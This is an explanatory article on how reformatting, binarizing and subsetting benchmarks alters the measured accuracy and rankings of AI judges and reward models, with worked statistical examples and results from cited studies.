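# How reformatting and subsetting benchmarks change conclusions about AI judges

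## How AI judges are tested and how benchmarks get converted

An AI judge is a model that rates or compares the outputs of AI systems. Most are language models prompted either to read a question and two answers and reply that one is better or that they tie, or to read a single answer and give it a mark. A reward model is an AI judge made by training a language model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. It gives any response a single number, which is higher for the kind of response people tend to prefer.

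Prompted judges and reward models both stand in for human raters, who are slow and expensive. Researchers use prompted judges to score chatbots. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to give responses that the reward model scores highly. They also use reward models in best-of-N sampling, where a chatbot writes several answers and the reward model picks one.

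Leaderboards are meant to help people pick a judge from dozens of candidates, but how much they help depends on the use. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between their scores on the benchmark and their results on other tasks. The scores predicted results much less well for RLHF. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots, and some high scorers did badly because they came from a different model lineage than the chatbot.

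Researchers test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which come from people or from a check such as a known correct answer. They often change the benchmark first, for example by grouping ratings into two classes, turning ratings into pairwise comparisons, dropping ties or keeping only some of the items. A conversion is any such change to a benchmark's labels, format, scoring or set of items made before the judges are scored. Conversions can be made by a benchmark's makers while building it or by other people when they reuse it.

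### Five benchmarks that recur

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) predates prompted judges and was built to test automatic metrics for summaries of news articles. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench. Six chatbots answered its questions, and 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses correctness instead of preference. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer to a hard question, both written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which takes most of its pairs from existing datasets. Its successor, RewardBench 2, relies mostly on new prompts from real users.

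| Benchmark | Size | Reference label | Official scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 articles, 16 summarization systems | Ratings from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, by 3 experts and 5 crowd workers | Rank correlation with the experts' ordering of the systems |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions, about 3,000 votes | First answer, second answer or tie | Agreement with ties (chance 33%) or without (chance 50%) |
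| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Which answer is correct | Share right after judging each pair in both orders; contradictory or doubly tied verdicts count as wrong |
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs, plus about 17,200 in "prior sets" | One chosen and one rejected response | Share of pairs where the chosen response scores higher, averaged over five sections, with prior sets at half weight |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts in six domains | One correct response among four (chance 25%) | Share right per domain, then a plain average; the Ties domain has its own formula |

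Even the reported size of a benchmark can vary. RewardBench's subsets add up to 2,985 pairs, but its appendix gives 2,958. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on a version with 2,981. The copy of RewardBench 2 on Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page has 1,824 items.

### Exact match, kappa and rank correlation

Exact match is the share of scored items on which the judge's label matches the reference label. If they match on 82 of 100 items, exact match is 82%. The metric is easy to understand, but it is also easily inflated when most items have the same reference label. If 80 of 100 answers are acceptable, a judge that labels every answer acceptable scores 80% without evaluating any of them.

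Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters give the same label. If they labelled items at random but used each label as often as they do now, they would still match on some items, and p_e is that share. Of the same 100 answers, 80 are acceptable and 20 are not. A lenient judge correctly labels 78 of the acceptable answers but only 4 of the bad ones, so p_o is 0.82. It labels 94 answers "acceptable" in total, so p_e = 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.06 = 0.764, and kappa is 0.24. A stricter judge correctly labels 64 of the acceptable answers and 16 of the bad ones. Its exact match is lower, at 0.80, but p_e is only 0.608, so kappa is 0.49. The lenient judge therefore scores higher on exact match but lower on kappa.

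The ranking of judges on MT-Bench also depends on the measure. Norman and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.6 first of 21 judges by exact match, at 0.851 against 0.849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By kappa, Gemini came first, with 0.511, and Claude Sonnet fourth, with 0.484. They attribute the gap between the two measures, 34 to 41 points for every judge, to chance agreement, but that is probably only part of the explanation. If Gemini's two figures covered the same pairs, chance agreement would have to be 0.69. That is far too high for labels they describe as balanced between first answer, second answer and tie, since an even three-way split gives 0.33. Their exact match excludes pairs that humans called a tie, while kappa most likely includes them. If so, the gap reflects both the different treatment of ties and the correction for chance.

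Ratings from 1 to 5 need a different measure, because missing by one step is better than missing by four. The usual choice is rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the items in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose people rank four summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and a judge swaps the middle two. Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of summaries. Five of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's rho uses the squared differences in rank, which are 0, 1, 1 and 0 here, so rho is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.80. Tau and rho differ even though they describe the same rankings, so a tau from one paper can't be compared directly with a rho from another.

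The meaning of a rank correlation also depends on what the lists contain. SummEval's scoring averages each system's ratings over the articles before ranking the systems, so errors on single summaries can cancel out. A judge can therefore do well on that test and still be poor at telling two summaries apart. Rank correlation can also be used to compare two leaderboards of judges, one from before a conversion and one from after.

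### One item on its way to a leaderboard

SummEval prints the ratings of three machine-written summaries of one of its articles, about a guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. One summary is clean, another has unclear pronouns and factual slips, and the last has its facts right but repeats words ("camera camera camera").

The first conversion is merging the raters' scores. On relevance, the experts gave the muddled summary 3.7 on average and the stuttering one 4.3, while the crowd workers gave them 4.0 and 3.2. A judge that prefers the stuttering summary is therefore right according to the experts and wrong according to the crowd. It is also wrong if all eight raters count equally, because the muddled summary then scores 3.9 and the stuttering one 3.6. Expert and crowd ratings had a correlation close to zero across the dataset, so this item is not unusual. The official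 scoring uses the experts, but taking the mean of their ratings is still a choice. Three ratings that average 3.7 could be 4, 4 and 3, with a median of 4, or 5, 3 and 3, with a median of 3.

Next, someone may convert the ratings to yes-or-no labels by choosing a cutoff. With a cutoff of 4, the experts' ratings make the stuttering summary relevant but not the muddled one, while a cutoff of 3.5 makes both relevant. A median split sets the cutoff at the dataset's median rating, so a summary's label depends on which other summaries are in the dataset.

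Scores can also be converted into pairs, which show which output won but not by how much. The stuttering summary beats the muddled one on relevance, loses badly on fluency (1.7 to 4.7) and wins narrowly on the average of all four dimensions. RewardBench built some of its pairs this way, from scores GPT-4 had given to MT-Bench answers. Easy pairs match a 10 with a 1, and hard pairs match a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6. People then checked the pairs and removed about 10% of the completions, but the labels originally came from an AI judge.

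A judge's output can be converted in the same way. Zheng and colleagues turned GPT-4's scores for single answers into pairwise verdicts. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues ran each prompted judge both ways, choosing among four responses and rating them one at a time, and reported the better result.

Converting ratings into pairs can produce ties. The experts gave both the clean summary and the stuttering one 5.0 for consistency, so neither wins on that dimension. A researcher can drop the pair, keep "tie" as a third class or give half credit. Judges can also declare a tie, or pick a different answer when the order is swapped. Zheng and colleagues count such a contradiction as a tie, while Tan and colleagues count it as an error in JudgeBench. Under the JudgeBench rule, a judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%, but the paper draws its line for random guessing at 50%.

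The choice of items can also change which judge scores higher. JudgeBench keeps only questions that GPT-4o sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly when sampled repeatedly. This makes the pairs hard to judge, especially for GPT-4o itself. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, and GPT-4o overtook it with 53.9%.

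The agreement measure often depends on earlier steps. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 20 datasets, collectively called JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench). It used kappa for categorical labels and Spearman's rho for grades. GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a rho of 0.50, but the two measures are not directly comparable, so this does not show that it grades better than it classifies. The study also replaced invalid answers with random labels, so a refusal could be counted as correct.

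There is some evidence on which measure to trust for reward models. LMArena, the organisation behind the voting site Chatbot Arena, trained a chatbot with several reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results for its *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that accuracy predicted those votes best, while Spearman's and Kendall's correlations had almost no relation to them.

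The last step is averaging the category scores, and the weights can change a model's rank. RewardBench gives its prior sets half weight. In its published top 20, stablelm-2-12b-chat is eighth with 77.4, behind Mistral-RM-for-RAFT with 78.7. Without the prior sets, stablelm scores 81.0 and moves up to sixth, while Mistral-RM-for-RAFT scores 79.2. Another judge in the top 20, prometheus-8x7b-v2.0, has no result on the prior sets, so its 75.3 is an average of the other four sections. This places it above Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO, which has a published score of 74.8 but averages 77.2 on the same four sections. RewardBench 2 weights its domains equally, so each of the 102 prompts in its Ties domain counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 in its Focus domain.

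### Why researchers convert

Cost is the most obvious reason that few teams test a judge at scale when it plays only a small part in their work. Norman and colleagues needed about 541,000 judgments to test 21 judges on three benchmarks. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) is a typical case of a smaller check. Its alignment test uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to score sentence completions from 0 to 10. To validate the judge, the researchers took 100 completions, balanced between low, middle and high scores, and had GPT-4.1-mini score them too. They then sorted the scores into bins and got a weighted kappa of 0.651. This is a sensible check of whether two judges agree, but it uses no human labels, and balancing the sample changes how often each label occurs, which changes kappa.

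Noisy labels are another reason to filter a dataset or give it less weight. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on older preference datasets has a ceiling of 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed with one another. They cite this noise as one reason for giving those datasets half weight, and they filtered one of them, Stanford Human Preferences, to widen the margin between ratings. Reducing noise is easy to defend because wrong labels lower the scores of good judges, but filtering for wide margins also removes the close calls.

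Some datasets have grades, some have votes, and some have tests that code passes or fails. Converting them all into pairs of a chosen and a rejected response lets a leaderboard report one number per judge. This format also suits reward models, which only need to give the chosen response a higher score.

### A changed score and a changed ranking

Converting a benchmark can change every judge's score without changing which judge ranks first. The ranking changes only if the conversion affects some judges' scores more than others. Suppose judge A gets 70 of 100 items right and judge B gets 66, and a researcher drops 20 contested items. If each judge got 10 of those right, A now scores 75% and B 70%, so A still ranks first. But if A got 14 of them right and B only 4, A stays at 70% while B rises to 77.5%. The ranks reverse, and someone choosing the top judge would now choose B.

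MT-Bench has an example of the harmless kind. On first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human votes 66% of the time when ties counted and 85% when they did not, and excluding ties reduced the number of votes from 1,343 to 859. Agreement between humans also rose, from 63% to 81%, so GPT-4 stayed slightly ahead. A shift like this doesn't affect the choice between judges, but it matters a lot when deciding whether a judge is good enough to use at all. The "over 80% agreement" for which Zheng and colleagues became known excludes ties.

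Rankings reverse easily when judges have similar kappas. On MT-Bench, the kappas of all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested lie within 13.5 points of each other, with an average gap of about 0.6 points between adjacent judges in the ranking. On JudgeBench, the same judges' kappas spread over 60.4 points, so larger changes are needed to reorder them.

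## What a median split does to a judge's measured quality

A median split is convenient because it puts roughly half the items in each class and nobody has to decide what counts as a good answer. Psychologists used the method for decades before AI judges existed, and statisticians have worked out exactly what it does to a correlation when the scores are normally distributed.

### How much a split shrinks the correlation

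Let X be the human rating of an item and Y the judge's score, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation r is the ordinary Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. If the two are jointly normal, then

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z is normally distributed noise that is independent of X.

Suppose a researcher splits the human ratings at their median, which is 0, but leaves the judge's scores alone. This is what happens when someone tests a reward model's scores against yes-or-no labels. Each human rating becomes D, which is +1 above the median and −1 below it. D also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its correlation with Y is the average of D × Y. The noise averages out to zero, which leaves r times the average of D × X. Since D always has the same sign as X, D × X is just the distance of X from zero, and for a normal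 variable that distance averages √(2/π). So

corr(D, Y) = √(2/π) · r ≈ 0.80r

Now suppose the researcher splits the judge's scores too. The correlation is then the share of items that human and judge put on the same side of the median, minus the share they put on opposite sides. To find those shares, plot each item at the point (X, Z). The cloud of points is round, because X and Z are independent and normal. The lines X = 0 and Y = 0 both pass through its centre and cross at an angle of arccos r. Human and judge disagree only in the two wedges between the lines, which hold a share arccos(r)/π of the points. The correlation is therefore

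1 − 2 · arccos(r)/π = (2/π) · arcsin r

This also gives the two measures that judge leaderboards tend to use. Exact match is 1 − arccos(r)/π. Both raters call half the items positive, so chance agreement is 0.5 and Cohen's kappa equals the correlation between the split labels.

| Original r | Human ratings split | Both split (also kappa) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 60% |
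| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 86% |

*The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) gives the 0.80 figure for a single split but wrongly applies the same shrinkage twice for a double split, giving 0.64r. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) corrects this. The error makes little difference for weak correlations, but at r = 0.9 it gives 0.57 instead of 0.71.

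The correlation falls because the split discards information. If 4 and 5 become "good" and 1 to 3 become "bad", a 3 and a 4 are as far apart as a 1 and a 5, while a 4 and a 5 are identical. Cohen expressed the loss as an equivalent reduction in sample size. With 80 cases and a true correlation of 0.30, a standard test has a 78% chance of detecting the correlation. Splitting one variable at the median lowers that chance to 57%, the same as with 50 unsplit cases. Splitting both lowers it to 39%, the same as with 32 unsplit cases. If the scores are normally distributed, splitting them away from the median reduces the correlation further. A single split multiplies the correlation by 0.80 at the median, but by 0.66 at one standard deviation from the mean.

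Splitting scores into three classes lowers the correlation much less than splitting them into two. With equal thirds, the calculation above gives 0.89r instead of 0.80r. Andrew Gelman's blog post *Beyond the median split* recommends coding the three classes as −1, 0 and 1, but says that keeping the full scale is still the most efficient choice.

### Why shrinkage alone keeps the judges in order

Both formulas rise with r, so one split or two lowers every judge's correlation with human ratings but leaves the ranking the same, as long as the judges fit the normal model. Cohen made a similar point about the test designers of the precomputer era, who often worked with correlations from split data. They mainly used these correlations to decide which test questions to keep, so it did little harm that all the values were too low.

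The order can still change by chance in a small sample. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.30. A median split raised the correlation in 2,430 of them, although it lowers the correlation in the population. With samples of 100 cases and a population correlation of 0.70, this happened only 12 times.

The order can also change when judges' errors don't fit the normal model. In that model the noise is equally large everywhere on the scale, but a real judge may be good at spotting terrible answers and poor at telling a good answer from an excellent one. Cohen acknowledged that a split can even raise a correlation when the relationship looks like a step, but considered such data uncommon in the behavioural sciences. They may be more common among AI judges. A judge that gives every acceptable answer a 4 and every bad one a 2 produces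 such a step, and the split doesn't lower its measured quality if the cut falls between acceptable and bad answers.

### Five items, two judges and four cuts

A reversal can occur even without sampling error, as a small example shows. Suppose people rate five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Judge A rates them 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, and judge B rates them 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5.

A swaps two pairs of neighbours and B swaps only one, so B has the higher Spearman's rho. A's squared rank differences add up to 4, which gives 1 − (6 × 4)/120 = 0.8. B's add up to 2, which gives 0.9.

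The median rating is 3 for the people and for both judges. If "above 3" counts as positive, the people's ratings make the fourth and fifth answers positive. Judge A's ratings give the same result, so it scores 100%. Judge B's ratings make the third and fifth positive, so it gets two of the five answers wrong and scores 60%. If "3 or above" counts as positive, both judges score 100%.

| Positive if the rating is | Judge A | Judge B |
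|---|---|---|
| 2 or above | 60% | 100% |
| 3 or above | 100% | 100% |
| above 3 | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 100% |

An error only counts if it crosses the cut. With the cut just above 3, both of A's swaps stay within a class and don't count, while B's only swap crosses the cut and makes two items wrong. The cuts at the ends of the scale favor B instead. Averaged over all four cuts, A scores 80% and B 90%, so B is ahead again. This average is a sensible summary because a rating that is off by three steps is wrong at three cuts, so errors count in proportion to their size.

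### When many ratings sit on the median

"Split at the median" is also an incomplete instruction, because someone still has to decide which class the median itself belongs to. In this example, that decision determines whether A wins or ties. In *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split*, Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) advise choosing whichever rule divides the data more evenly. That doesn't help here, because the five answers divide 2 to 3 under one rule and 3 to 2 under the other. They also suggest using scales with seven, nine or more points so that fewer ratings share the median, but someone reusing a benchmark can't change the scale after the raters have finished.

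On short scales, a large share of ratings can fall exactly at the median. *LLMJudge* (2024) set up a challenge in which participants had language models grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. *Judging the Judges* (2025) lists how often each submitted judge used each grade. The submission simple1 has a median of 1, and 50% of its roughly 4,400 grades are exactly 1, so 32% of the passages are positive if the median counts as negative and 82% if it counts as positive. For the submission cot2, whose median is 2, the corresponding figures are 5% and 53%.

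These two judges have different medians on the same passages, so it matters whether a judge's ratings are split at its own median or at the human one. A lenient judge might give the five answers above ratings of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. Its own median is 4, so only the last two answers count as positive, and it agrees perfectly with the people. If its ratings are split at the human median of 3 instead, the third answer also counts as positive and agreement drops to 80%. Splitting each judge at its own median doesn't penalize leniency. That may be reasonable for a judge that only has to rank answers, but it isn't for one whose raw scores are used to decide which answers to accept.

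The median also moves when the items change. An answer with a human rating of 3 is labeled good in a sample rated 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, where the median is 2, but bad in a sample rated 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, where the median is 4. A judge that gives the answer the same verdict both times could be right in one sample and wrong in the other. MacCallum and colleagues warn about this problem when comparing psychology studies, since the "high" group in one study may not resemble the "high" group in another. In a benchmark, adding a few weak chatbots to the pool can lower the median enough that mediocre answers are labeled good.

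### What happened when researchers cut relevance grades

A cutoff fixed in advance doesn't shift with the data as a median does, and fixed cutoffs are common. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) tested panels of AI judges on several converted datasets. They counted comments with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more as toxic, and they grouped PolitiFact's six grades of truthfulness into two classes of three, with "half true" on the true side and "barely true" on the false side. They also used fixed thresholds to turn the judges' numerical scores into labels.

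Research on search engines has a firmer convention. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which organises shared tests of search systems, uses the same scale from 0 to 3 as the challenge above, and counts 0 and 1 as non-relevant and 2 and 3 as relevant. Under *LLMJudge*'s definitions of the grades, this cut separates passages that contain at least some answer to the query from those that at most seem related to it. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) followed the convention and found a kappa of 0.26 between GPT-3.5 and human assessors, compared with 0.52 between two sets of human judgments in an earlier, similar experiment.

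*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) cleanly compares graded and binary labels. Four Gemini models, all now old, graded passages from TREC's 2019 and 2020 tests on the four-point scale. The researchers calculated kappa on those grades, then merged them into two classes and calculated it again. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on the same two collections.

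| Study | Judge | 2019 graded | 2019 binary | 2020 graded | 2020 binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balog and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.268 | 0.461 | 0.230 | 0.370 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.204 | 0.462 | 0.192 | 0.359 |
| | Gemini 1 Pro | 0.139 | 0.337 | 0.144 | 0.273 |
| | Gemini 1 Nano | −0.002 | 0.007 | −0.011 | −0.003 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B | 0.215 | 0.421 | 0.235 | 0.338 |
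| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.163 | 0.304 | 0.149 | 0.265 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.150 | 0.369 | 0.140 | 0.293 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 0.107 | 0.246 | 0.088 | 0.163 |

Every judge scores higher on binary labels except Nano, which is near zero throughout. The shrinkage derived above applies to correlation, which gives credit for near misses, so a split can only remove detail. Plain kappa on four grades instead treats a 2 in place of a 3 as completely wrong, and merging those grades turns the miss into a match. Whether binarization makes a judge look better or worse therefore depends on the measure used before the split.

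The conversion also changes a conclusion. On graded labels, Gemini 1.5 Flash is clearly ahead of the larger 1.5 Pro in both years, and Balog and colleagues concluded that a larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. On binary labels, Flash loses most of its lead and the two are practically level. Pro is ahead in 2019, but only by 0.001, which is too small a margin to be meaningful.

Among the open models, Llama is ahead of Mistral on graded labels but behind it on binary labels in both years. Yu and colleagues prompted the models separately for a grade and for a yes-or-no verdict, so this reversal, though it looks more convincing, doesn't come from rescoring the same answers. The separate prompts seem to matter, because the models overrated passages less often when the researchers converted their grades to binary labels than when they asked for a binary verdict directly.

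The clearest reversal from only cutting the scale is in the LLMJudge challenge results. *Judging the Judges* reports each submission's agreement with the human labels on the full scale and at all three possible cuts.

| Submission | Four grades | 0 against 1–3 | 0–1 against 2–3 | 0–2 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cot2 | 0.326 | 0.217 | 0.243 | 0.200 |
| simple1 | 0.281 | 0.050 | 0.286 | 0.153 |
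| thomas2 | 0.385 | 0.294 | 0.289 | 0.223 |
| reason0 | 0.387 | 0.263 | 0.338 | −0.034 |

The judge cot2 scores higher than simple1 on the full scale and at two of the cuts, but lower at the middle cut, which is the TREC convention. This is probably because the two are lenient at different points on the scale, much like judges A and B in the five-item example. At the middle cut, cot2 calls 53% of the passages relevant and simple1 only 32%, whereas at the lowest cut simple1 calls 82% relevant and cot2 75%. The bottom two rows show an extreme case. On four grades reason0 and thomas2 are almost equal, but reason0 scores 0.05 higher at the middle cut and 0.26 lower at the top one, where it does slightly worse than chance.

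None of these studies used a median split. One could reverse a ranking of AI judges, but no published study appears to have ranked them before and after a median split. The closest example is the swap between cot2 and simple1. Splitting each judge's own grades as evenly as possible would put both cuts between 1 and 2, where simple1 takes the lead. The human grades may divide at a different point, though, which could change the result.

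### The case for two classes

Iacobucci and colleagues argue that median splits are harmless in a common kind of experiment, where researchers split one measured trait and combine it with a randomly assigned treatment. In their simulations, the split weakened the apparent effect of the trait but didn't create false effects of the treatment. The same journal published two replies. *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015) disputes the argument and reports technical errors in the simulations. *A researcher's guide to regression, discretization, and median splits of continuous variables* (2015) argues that keeping the original variable avoids many drawbacks. In a rebuttal, *The median split* (2015), Iacobucci and colleagues maintained that splits are fine when the independent variables are uncorrelated.

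This dispute has little bearing on AI judges because it is mostly about whether a split leads to false discoveries about other variables. A benchmark measures how closely a judge's scores follow the human ratings, and Iacobucci and colleagues agree that a split makes that relationship look weaker. They suggest using a larger sample to make up for the lost statistical power. That would reduce the noise in a comparison of judges, but it wouldn't reveal errors that a split hides within a class.

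They also argue, more convincingly but only in passing, that a doctor may see symptoms as a matter of degree but still has to decide whether to treat. Some AI judges are also used to make yes-or-no decisions. If a judge's only task is to block toxic comments, it doesn't matter whether it can rank the harmless ones, and a two-class score measures the right thing. However, this argument supports splitting the scores at the point where the decision changes, which need not be the median. Machine translation researchers have moved away from two-class scoring with Soft Pairwise Accuracy, which keeps degrees of confidence where an older measure counted only wins and losses.

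The best theoretical case for two classes comes from Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*. They asked when an AI judge can put a group of chatbots in the right order if no reference labels are available at all, even with unlimited data. With two levels, correct and incorrect, the conditions are mild. Suppose the judge accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of incorrect ones, and these shares are the same for every chatbot. If a chatbot is correct a share π of the time, the judge accepts

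f + π(t − f)

of its answers. Nobody needs to know t or f. As long as t is larger than f, a better chatbot gets more answers accepted, so the ranking is right even if the judge is poor. Vossler and colleagues also cover judges that treat their own answers differently. In that case the ranking needs at least two judges and four chatbots.

With three or more levels, the guarantee fails. Say a judge gives chatbot P's answers a 1, 2 or 3 in 20%, 40% and 40% of cases, and chatbot Q's in 40%, 10% and 50%. If the judge is always right, P is better, with an average of 2.2 against 2.1. But if the judge gives a 3 to half of the answers that deserve a 2 and scores the rest correctly, then 80% of P's answers deserve a 2 and none deserve a 3. P's true average is then 1.8 and Q's is 2.0, so Q is better. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so more data from the same judge can't show which case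 is true.

The result applies to ranking candidates, the chatbots whose answers the judge scores, and not to ranking judges. Unlike the example, a benchmark for judges has reference labels, which show directly how often each judge mistakes a 2 for a 3.

The theorem also assumes that true quality has only two levels, whereas a median split merges five levels into two. After a cut at "4 or above", one chatbot's good answers may be mostly 5s and another's mostly 4s. A judge will probably recognise the 5s more often, so t will differ between the chatbots, and the condition that made the ranking reliable will no longer hold.

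## How reliably 100 items can rank judges

A median split discards information no matter how many items a benchmark has. Testing judges on a slice, a small sample of the benchmark such as 100 items, keeps every label unchanged but makes the scores depend partly on which items happen to be sampled.

### The margin of error of one score

Suppose a judge agrees with the reference label on a share p of all the items that a benchmark could have contained. Its score on n randomly drawn items then varies around p with a standard error of

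SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a judge with 80% accuracy on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from roughly 72% to 88%. Halving that margin takes four times as many items.

This calculation treats the benchmark as a sample from a larger pool of unseen questions, as Miller (2024) does in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Someone who only wants to predict a judge's score on the full benchmark faces a smaller error, because the subset is already part of that benchmark. The standard error is then multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of items in the benchmark and n the number in the subset. For 100 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, this lowers the standard error from 4 points to 3.4. The correction makes almost no difference for a benchmark with thousands of items.

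### Two judges on the same items

Judges tested on the same items tend to do well on the same ones, so some of the chance variation from sampling items affects their scores equally. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one judge's score from the other's on each item. Only items that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference.

If judge A has a true accuracy of 80%, judge B has 76%, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of items, then A alone is right on 12% of items and B alone on 8%, since these shares sum to 20% and differ by 4 points. A's score minus B's on a single item is +1, −1 or 0, with mean 0.04 and variance 0.12 + 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.1984. On 100 items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.1984/100), or 4.5 points, which is larger than the 4-point gap. If each judge had its own sample of 100 items, the standard error would be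 5.9 points.

With an error of this size, B scores higher than A on about 16% of 100-item slices and ties with A on another 6%, so about one slice in five does not rank the better judge first.

Even when A leads, the lead is usually weak evidence that A is the better judge. Typically, the judges differ on 20 items, and A wins 12 of them. If the judges were equally good, each of those items would be a coin toss, and 20 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8 about half the time. A would need to win at least 15 of the 20 for the lead to be significant at the 5% level.

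Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. Miller's formula for the number of items needed for 80% power at the 5% level gives, in this case,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1984/0.04² ≈ 970

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 100 items, the power is only about 14%. Miller's own example has a 3-point gap and graded scores, and happens to need almost the same number, 969. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

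Ranking the judges correctly takes fewer items than proving that the ranking is correct. With 340 items, B, the worse judge, leads only about 4% of the time. Someone who has to pick one of the two, and loses little by picking the slightly worse one, can reasonably stop at 340.

The size of the gap matters most. The table keeps the share of items on which the judges differ at 20%.

| True gap | Weaker judge ahead on 100 items | Judges level on 100 items | Items for 80% power |
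|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 8% | 3,920 |
| 4 points | 16% | 6% | 970 |
| 6 points | 7% | 4% | 430 |
| 10 points | 1% | 1% | 150 |

The number of items needed also depends on how often the judges differ. With the same 4-point gap, 290 items are enough if the judges differ on only 6% of items, but almost 2,000 are needed if they differ on 40%. Two prompts for the same model are therefore usually easier to tell apart than two unrelated models with the same gap.

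### A leaderboard of close judges

Adding judges makes the top place much less reliable. Suppose one judge has a true accuracy of 80%, nine others have 76%, and any two differ on 20% of items. By the same normal approximation, the best judge comes first on only about 43% of 100-item slices.

The winner's score is also likely to be too high. If 20 judges all had a true accuracy of 80%, the best and worst would be about 12 points apart on an average slice, and the top one would score about 86%. A fair estimate of the winner's accuracy needs fresh items. Testing every pair of judges for significance would also produce false positives. A leaderboard of 21 judges, like the one Norman and colleagues compiled, has 210 pairs, and even if all the judges were equally good, about ten pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level.

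Experiments with real models give similar numbers. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) took published results of up to 470 language models on four question-answering benchmarks, drew small subsets and checked how often each subset ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark. The study tested models answering questions rather than judges, but a judge's accuracy is also the share of items it answers correctly. For each subset size, they found the smallest accuracy gap between two models at which the orders matched at least 80% of the time. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, that gap was 16 points with 10 items, 4 points with 100 and 1 point with 1,000 under one method of choosing items. The 4-point result for 100 items is close to the worked case above, where A leads on 78% of slices.

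Yauney and colleagues also tested 32 models of the same size, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on the benchmark MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, no method could reliably rank models less than 5 points apart, and 51% of the pairs were that close. Top places were more stable than middle ones because the best model was usually far ahead of most others. This helps somewhat when the goal is only to find the best judge, but not if several judges are close together at the top.

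The number of annotations needed to rank judges reliably also depends on the measure. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) compared two measures, using 6,500 annotations for each. One was agreement with human votes on single items, and the other was the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking of 26 chatbots and the human ranking. A judge with 72 billion parameters agreed with humans 50% of the time and one with 32 billion agreed 48% of the time, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the larger judge was clearly better on this measure. The smaller judge had the higher rank correlation, 0.90 to 0.88, but the standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.07, so the difference is too small to show which judge was better.

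Picking a single best judge may not be necessary. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found that combining a whole panel of judges, after calibrating it on labelled items, gave better probability estimates than keeping only the most accurate judges. Calibration also needs labels, but keeping a weak judge in the panel does less harm than mistakenly choosing it as the best.

### What the simple formula leaves out

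The formula assumes that every item is an independent draw. Benchmarks often break this assumption by building several items from one prompt. If a judge misunderstands the prompt, it may get all of them wrong. With m items per prompt and a correlation of ρ between the results on items that share a prompt, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

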